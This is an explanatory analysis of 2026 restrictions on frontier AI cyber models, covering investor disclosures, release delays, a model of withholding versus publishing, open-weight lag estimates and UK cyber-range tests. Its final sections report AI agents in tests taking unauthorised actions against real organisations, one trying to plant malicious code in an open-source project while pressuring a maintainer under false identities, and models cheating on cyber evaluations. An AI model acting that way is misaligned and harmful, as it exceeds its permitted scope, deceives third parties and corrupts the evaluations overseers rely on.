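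Anthropic also warned investors about US restrictions that do not yet exist. These could require controls on who uses its models, stop it from serving customers linked to China, or limit which models it deploys. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic also told investors that competitors in less regulated countries might then develop faster. In November, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress, which could bring further safety requirements.

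Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan thought its risk disclosures might be the wildest ever from a company planning to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and took the filing to mean that the company would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did. Both readings are possible because a prospectus is partly a legal defence. A company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, so it has good reason to disclose even unlikely ones. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers thought shareholders might sue over than of how likely its executives thought a catastrophe was.

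OpenAI announced in June that it had filed for its own listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The filing was confidential, so investors could not use it to check whether OpenAI, which was on better terms with Washington, saw the same risks.

Investment writers had also started to ask how Anthropic would handle another order. Before the prospectus became public, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* advised readers to search it for the word "deemed", as in the deemed-export rule, and to find out whether Anthropic could now restrict access by nationality. A newsletter's advice is weak evidence of what large investors thought, but the question was a good one, because Anthropic had been unable to do this in June, which led to the complete shutdown.

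### Insurance

Insurers could in principle provide an independent judgement of the danger, because they lose money if they set premiums too low. They would have to estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. They could also charge developers less if they have better safeguards.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers usually rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, but a blackout or an epidemic would produce many claims at once. This was the view of a potential buyer of insurance, however, not an insurer that had refused to sell it. It also concerned the worst cases, so it doesn't help much in estimating what a hospital pays for an ordinary cyber policy.

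If insurance can't cover a catastrophe, the developer pays until its money runs out and the victims bear the remaining losses. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have less reason than potential victims to worry about the worst outcomes.

### What customers did when the models disappeared

Customers first responded in June by asking for the models back. On 14 June, two days after the order, more than 100 cybersecurity and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

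The letter shows that people who use such models for security disagreed with officials, but most signatories had probably not seen the Amazon findings behind the order. Some worked for companies with money at stake. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud service, although Google also sells competing models and could have gained from the shutdown.

Individual customers disagreed more than the letter suggests. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, saw no need to restrict Mythos yet but thought later models might justify it. He distinguished between understanding a flaw and using it to carry out a whole operation. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, worried that a broad ban would slow patching and push people towards "less transparent channels", because security teams often employ foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg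 Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check AI users' nationality.

One precaution is to buy from several suppliers, but switching takes time. The Pentagon had every reason to hurry, yet about three months after it broke with Anthropic, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported, so as much as a third may have remained. Anthropic's customers had about five hours to switch in June. A second supplier would have helped only those who had already tested its models on their own work. Even that might not help if the government restricted several developers for the same reason, as it nearly did two weeks later when it limited GPT-5.6.

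The shutdown does not seem to have driven away many customers. By the end of September, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But much of that growth came before June, and a business can increase its spending on Claude while preparing to replace it.

### Whether banks and operators judge the danger for themselves

In April, banks and officials were mostly responding to the same warning from Anthropic. US officials alerted the largest banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, so an official who later cited the banks' concern as confirmation would have been counting that warning twice.

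Some developers also warned about risk more than others. The Financial Times analysed company statements, articles and social media posts for 2026 and found that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were about risk, regulation or restrictions. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) gives the figure for OpenAI and Sam Altman as 0.6 per 1,000. An investor or bank relying on these statements could easily have concluded that Anthropic's models were much more dangerous than OpenAI's, even though part of the difference was in how the companies talked.

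People who had used the models could judge more independently. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it did not have to rely on the Treasury's account. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an analysis for business readers, found Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos justified, partly because Fable seemed to its author to belong to a new generation of models. But using a model shows more about what it can do than about how many attackers will use it or how much damage they will cause. A bank's security team may understand a model's capabilities better than officials do and still depend on intelligence agencies to estimate the number of attackers and the likely damage.

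The best evidence that access is worth having comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing. Companies with Mythos published more information about flaws in their software, with no detectable decline in the measured quality of that information. Disclosures did not change when the programme began at the Chinese companies used for comparison, such as Huawei and Lenovo, which had weaker Chinese models, so the increase is less likely to have been part of a worldwide trend. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the model from the effects of other things that came with the programme, such as free use and pressure to show results.

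The study also found that outside researchers without Mythos moved their searches to code the model had not reached. Software makers left out of the programme may therefore have received more attention from human experts. Power companies and hospitals benefit less directly. They mostly install patches that other companies write, so they gain from Glasswing only if they can install them fast enough. They may also still want a model to check their own unusual equipment.

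### Caution, speed or access

Operators' strongest interest is getting access for themselves, which does not always mean they want faster public release. A bank that already has Mythos does not need the public to have it too, and might prefer that attackers get it later. The White House had a similar interest in April, when it opposed adding more Glasswing members partly to protect the government's own service. The executives who wrote in June wanted coders and security teams to have the models back, after the order had taken away both the restricted model and the public one.

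Investors have more reason to want speed, because computing costs continue during a delay, but they also want a developer to stay on good terms with Washington. Bove argues that open hostility could have hindered Anthropic's listing. This pressure can make developers cautious for reasons that have little to do with danger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of building better tools. Early government testing could satisfy both officials and shareholders, but it reduces the danger only if the tests are good.

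Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to push for either speed or caution. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. The company's charter also requires it to balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Shareholders who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. The company could also afford to wait, since it had about $131 billion in hand by Mowshowitz's count.

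## What restrictions do to the pace of innovation

Anthropic could withstand a six-week wait in November 2026, but a delay also affects everyone who would have used the model or built something with it. How much they lose depends partly on how long the delays are compared with the normal time between releases.

Before the restrictions began, the time between releases was short. Based on Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI released a new main model every 65 days on average between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, not counting the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic released a new Opus model every 82 days on average between May 2025 and April 2026.

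| Model | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Days | Share of the developer's usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April | Public model of the same class (Fable 5), 9 June | 63 | 77% |
| Fable 5 | Shutdown, 12 June | Return, 1 July | 19 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June | Public release, 9 July | 13 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities, 6 August | Public release, 3 September | 28 | 43% |
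| Anthropic's latest model | Delay announced, 30 November | Mid-January 2027 at the earliest | At least 42 | At least 51% |

The 63 days for Mythos Preview probably overstate how long fear delayed public access, because Anthropic's leaked draft described the model as expensive and not ready for general release. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone nine days after announcing that it was withholding Mythos Preview. The 28 days for Astra include testing that OpenAI would have done anyway.

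OpenAI's release schedule shows little lasting damage from the restrictions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public 77 days after GPT-5.5, 12 days longer than its average gap between releases. It released Astra only 56 days after that, even though it had slowed its work in August. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI might have been faster still without the restrictions. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a bigger loss to customers than a delay of a few weeks.

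Review delays add up only if a company stops other work while a model waits. Suppose officials review every OpenAI model for 30 days before release. If the company trains the next model in the meantime, each model reaches the public 30 days late, and the delay never grows. If the company has to stop work until each review ends, the interval between models rises from 65 days to 95, and the company falls nearly four months further behind its old schedule every year.

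### Who is actually delayed

Withholding a model protects people from an attacker only until the attacker can get an equally good one elsewhere, and the developer has little control over when that happens. In April the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was only months away, and some foreign models may have fewer guardrails than American ones, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

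The delay also depends on who is seeking access. A state agency may be able to steal a model's weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital can do almost none of this, so a restriction aimed at the agency could delay the hospital longer than the agency.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this concern mathematically. In it, a laboratory with a dual-use AI model can keep access under its control, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. The choice affects sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who mostly use whatever is easy to get, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

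Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, which they find at yearly rates *λ*<sub>S</sub> and *λ*<sub>D</sub> respectively. A group with rate *λ* waits 1/*λ* years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

Harm rises with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do:

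*gap* = *Δ*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>S</sub>*X*<sub>S</sub> − (*q*<sub>D</sub> + *ηn*)*X*<sub>D</sub>

Here *Δ*<sub>0</sub> is the gap at the start, and each *X* is 1 if the group has the capability and 0 if it does not. Each *q* is how useful the capability is to that group, *n* is how widely a policy reaches defenders, and *η* is how much extra protection comes from having many of them, since each knows different software. Commey then adds up the consequences over time:

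*W* = ∫ *e*<sup>−*ρt*</sup>(*b* − *H*) d*t* − *I*

Welfare, *W*, is the yearly benefit of access, *b*, minus the yearly harm, *H*, with later years discounted at the rate *ρ*. *H* includes misuse by opportunistic attackers. The term *I* is a one-time loss, included mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

Commey's main result is that controlled access gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster (*λ*<sub>S</sub> > *λ*<sub>D</sub>). In that case, if the capability is equally useful to both groups, publishing the model helps defenders more than it helps these attackers.

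The laboratory may still be right not to publish, because opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get the capability, and publication gives them nearly all of its benefit. In a simplified version of the model, publishing can be better above some value of *λ*<sub>S</sub> and control better below it. But if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, control is better however quickly the sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

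Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that the chance of finding one stays the same over time. The last assumption looks wrong for rival developers, who are unlikely to match a new model in its first week. It is more reasonable for leaks and theft, which can happen at any time. For example, unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

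### A rival three months behind, and one twelve months behind

Suppose a laboratory gives selected defenders a new model today and plans to publish it in *τ* years. The defenders turn access into working protection at a rate *μ*. The chance that they finish before sophisticated attackers get an equivalent, and before publication, is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>)*τ*</sup>)

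Commey uses *μ* = 2.5 as an illustration, meaning defenders need about five months on average. *λ*<sub>S</sub> is 4 if attackers need an average of three months to get an equivalent, and 1 if they need twelve.

| | Average rival lag of 3 months | Average rival lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers still have no equivalent after six months | 14% | 61% |
| Chance that they still have none after a year | 2% | 37% |
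| Chance that defenders finish first, with a one-year head start | 38% | 69% |
| The same, with a six-week head start | 20% | 24% |
| The same, with a six-week head start and defenders who work twice as fast | 36% | 42% |

If a laboratory gives defenders a year-long head start with a model and a rival is three months behind, attackers will probably have an equivalent before the defenders have finished. Keeping the model from everyone else for the other nine months then achieves little. If the rival is twelve months behind, the same policy works more often than not.

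When the head start is only six weeks, the length of the delay Anthropic announced in November, the rival's lag hardly matters because the head start usually ends before the rival catches up. Doubling the defenders' speed then helps much more than quadrupling the rival's lag. The formula is too pessimistic about hosted models, though, because it assumes that attackers get the full capability at public release. A hosted model's safeguards may still keep it from most of them after that.

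Commey also compared all four policies in a computer model. With the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years did best, narrowly beating immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey changed the range of values, the share for controlled access varied between 7.7% and 32.3%. Because the inputs are illustrative and not drawn from data, these percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. The comparison is more useful for identifying which facts a developer would need to know.

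### How far behind the rivals are

One of those facts is how long a rival takes to catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI ran open-weight and closed models on the same 70 short tasks, some suited to a technical novice and others to a security expert. For each open-weight model, it then looked for an earlier closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two release dates.

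GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such simulations. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

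AI models' cyber capabilities can change substantially in a few months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leading models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend, so the gap may now be larger.

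Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, scored 32% in a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, it never achieved the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Closed models also kept a clear advantage in the hardest tests by the security company Irregular, but K3 solved some tasks that no publicly evaluated model had solved by the end of 2025, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

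By December an open-weight model had caught up with one of the models Washington restricted in June. AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had breached.

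Limiting Mythos 5 to approved defenders therefore kept that level of skill from the public for about five months. The delay may have been shorter for attackers who had other routes to it and longer for those who could not run such a large model. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the result does not show that either model could get into a well-protected company. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since July. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027.

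Other estimates also put the lag at months rather than years. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind on hacking, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the American frontier in general ability, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. The model was an estimated five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on AISI's simulated network it did worse than a mid-range Claude model from seven months earlier.

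CAISI calculated its figure with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference *θ* − *δ*. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then checks when the leading American models had the same ability. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks, which a simple average could not do fairly. CAISI included non-public tests and chose all its tests before seeing the results. A developer can pick the benchmarks on which its model does best, so CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's.

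All these figures measure the time between releases, not the time until an attacker can use a model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors linked together. Most people who can download the model therefore cannot run it on their own equipment, but well-funded groups can, and others may be able to rent access.

The lag may also depend on the restrictions themselves. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models' answers, withholding a model also slows the rivals who would copy it. A lag measured from models that anyone could query would then understate how long withholding a model delays rivals.

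### What defenders can do with the time

A head start protects people only if defenders find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and get the patch onto the machines that need it. Of these steps, AI has most clearly sped up finding flaws, as the surge in newly recorded flaws in April and May suggests.

There is much less evidence on repairs. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in April, but that count dates from the start of Project Glasswing, so it is weak evidence of how quickly partners worked afterwards. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. It had begun receiving reports, but Commey points out that the announcement gave no repair times or measure of harm prevented.

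Publishing a patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker can use a model that understands the fix, even if that model couldn't have found the flaw itself. A head start of several months on finding flaws could therefore shrink to days once the fix is public, unless the update reaches users just as quickly.

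People's capacity to deal with so many flaws is another limit. After a wave of critical flaws in October, the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency cyber responders were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but expected the number of flaws to take a long time to level off. Hospitals have a harder problem than software companies. One critic of open weights told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The first partners in Glasswing were mostly companies that could repair software quickly, so their experience may give too hopeful a picture of how other organizations will cope.

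These limits weaken the case for long delays. If repairs are slow because a hospital has only two technicians, withholding a model for another month gives them another month to make them, while hiring a third technician would help for years. OpenAI's subsidies for small operators address this problem more directly than its release decisions do.

### Whether caution helps foreign rivals

Opponents of government review argue that it slows American companies while their foreign competitors carry on. Chinese developers do not need Washington's approval, and the White House's framework exempts open-weight models, which many of them publish. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 a week after OpenAI could finally sell GPT-5.6 to everyone. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in web-page coding tests by the evaluator Arena, and Axios concluded that it had nearly erased the American lead. Government tests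 that month support a narrower conclusion, because K3 was close to the best models on one kind of coding but far behind on hacking.

Price may be a bigger threat to American companies than delay. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) says the United States has bet on frontier models to keep its lead and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Ending government review would do little to narrow that price gap.

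Restrictions did not cause the lag to narrow. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares open-weight models with American ones released by February 2026, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The lag stayed about the same after the summer's restrictions. This is the best evidence against the claim that the United States has already lost its lead through caution, but it can't rule out later damage. Rivals have yet to match the models that developers delayed in August and November.

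The length of the delays sets a rough upper limit on the harm so far. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted thirteen days, which is 6% to 11% of a lag of four to seven months. Six weeks is a fifth to a third of that lag. A delay of that length would matter a lot if it happened with every model and work on the next one stopped each time.

Defenders of the restrictions reply that internal work often continued, and in some cases it did. Anthropic still had Mythos Preview while the public waited, and OpenAI still had GPT-5.6. But both companies paused some training in the summer, and in November Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a model. Developers use their models to write code and help with research, so limiting internal use could slow the next model as well as the current one. The companies imposed these pauses and limits themselves, so they are not evidence that government review slows development.

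Another reply is that a serious incident could slow the field far more than any review. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, about as long as the government's limits on GPT-5.6 lasted, and paused its largest run for longer, even though nobody died and no power grid failed. An attack that caused a blackout would presumably bring a much longer halt, perhaps by law, but this is a guess. The argument also justifies only restrictions that make such an attack less likely. A review of the public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI's own tests.

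Restrictions can also send customers directly to foreign models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July after commercial models refused to help it analyse the break-in. It would have had a good reason to run a model locally anyway, because doing so kept sensitive records inside the company. This case is well documented, but nobody has shown how many other customers have switched for the same reason.

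Developers' opinions are a poor guide to how much restriction is right. Commey points out that a company with a closed model earns subscription revenue from controlled access even if the control protects nobody. A company that publishes weights can win users and undercut a competitor's product while misuse harms other people. Both have reasons to describe what suits them as good for security or innovation.

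We can work out from release dates and test scores how long the delays were and roughly how far behind the rivals are, but not how many products or discoveries the delays prevented. Commey also lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to get a substitute by any route, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate security work. Developers could record the last two for their own access schemes. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how much protection the months of restricted access to Mythos provided.

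## Whether the fear matches the evidence on cyberattacks

Nobody knows how many attacks the 2026 restrictions prevented. It is easier to check whether people feared the right models at the right times.

### What it would mean for fear to track risk

Fear tracks risk if developers and officials put stricter limits on models that add more harm, and if their alarm rises and falls with the evidence. Officials could overestimate every model's danger and still rank the models correctly.

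The limits should follow marginal risk rather than raw skill. A rough formula for the harm a model adds is:

*added harm* = *a* × *s* × *d* − *p*

Here *a* is the number of times attackers try to use the model, and *s* is the share of attempts that get past its safeguards. *d* is the average extra damage from each success, compared with the attacker's next-best tool, and *p* is the damage defenders prevent by using the model. There are no good figures for most of these, but the formula shows how a very skilled model with strong safeguards can add less harm than a weaker model without them.

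Researchers can test a model's hacking ability before its release, but the tests are a poor guide to how many attackers will use it. A model can be excellent at hacking while most criminals keep using stolen passwords. Evidence of use comes from investigating real attacks, which takes longer and misses a lot. Damage matters most but shows up last, so a government that waited for it would act too late.

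### The UK tests from April to December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. An AI agent starts with a foothold in the network and a goal, and has to work out how to reach it. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

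| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
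| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which test one skill at a time. No model could solve any of those challenges before April 2025.

The results on The Last Ones can't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public, because ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a difference, because only the newer Mythos Preview had finished it.

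These early ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the tests probably understated the danger in one respect, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with a bigger budget might get further.

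AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. By May the measure was close to its limit, because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours. With so few long tasks, AISI could tell that models had improved a great deal but not exactly how much.

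It therefore built harder ranges in consultation with the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network whose designers considered likely attacks in advance and commissioned a security review. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network contains no intentionally planted route for an attacker, so a model has to find weaknesses the designers did not know about.

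GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at that price. Money would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who had the model without its safeguards.

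Twelve successes in twelve attempts make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 75%. But all the attempts were on one network, so they don't show how often the model could break into others. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If Sol had the same extra access, the error cannot explain why it failed where the Astra models succeeded, but the error could still have made the network easier to break into.

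AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April and says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called it "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

Test scores can also be too high because a model cheats. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut may succeed without the skill the test is supposed to measure, so evaluators have to examine how it succeeded.

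### Independent benchmarks

Other tests also show a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to plan a whole attack, carry it out and recover from its own mistakes. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Irregular's tests on real software and hardware gave more uneven results. Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The Elite result is still a useful check on Zero Energy, because it shows that Astra could not defeat some targets.

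Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known browser flaws. The test therefore cannot measure further improvement.

The best models had nearly mastered every public test that Epoch AI found for finding flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably much easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not make the small models equivalent to Mythos Preview, but it suggests that part of the ability people feared in April was already widely available.

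### What attackers have done

Warnings about AI-driven attacks came well before any visible rise in them. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

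In early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains Linux's core had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate, although Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents".

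On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security tests that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that one of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

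The two November statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting many more flaws in total, and investigators may take weeks to recognise a trend. Still, the later one is the best evidence so far that AI is changing what attackers do.

The NCSC's findings are weaker evidence for restricting frontier models. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already get. AI let them work faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. Much of the growth came from combining the tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Limits on hosted models would not affect the open models. Developers do have reason to check accounts carefully, because some resellers may be selling access to models that are supposed to have safeguards. The attacks were also noisy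 and therefore easy to detect, and basic security measures could have prevented nearly all of them.

Developers' reports describe a few cases in more detail, such as the misuse of Claude Code in 2025, because the developer has the attacker's conversations with the model. Investigators usually have only the damaged network to examine, and if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, no company has a record of the conversations.

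Automated attacks existed long before frontier models, so speed alone does not prove that an attacker used AI. Investigators may recognise noisy AI attacks more easily than careful ones, and so miss the most skilled users. Once officials start looking for AI use, they will probably find more of it even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

Even perfect records of AI use would not show how much harm AI adds. Suppose a country has 200 serious intrusions in one quarter, 10 with AI's help, and 210 in the next, 60 with AI's help. Intrusions using AI have risen by 50, but the total has risen by only 10. Most of the new AI users may be criminals who would have attacked anyway. AI might also have helped defenders prevent some intrusions, in which case the small rise in the total would understate how much AI helped attackers.

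The recorded damage is still far below what people feared in April. Neither the attack on the European Commission nor the break-in at Hugging Face is known to have killed anyone or caused a blackout. The NCSC's most serious warning is a forecast of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

### When models reached real systems during tests

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved no attacker. Over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reported in September that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

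AISI had its own incident in late July, while comparing seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

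In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and it was apparently still trying to solve the exercise. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being alert.

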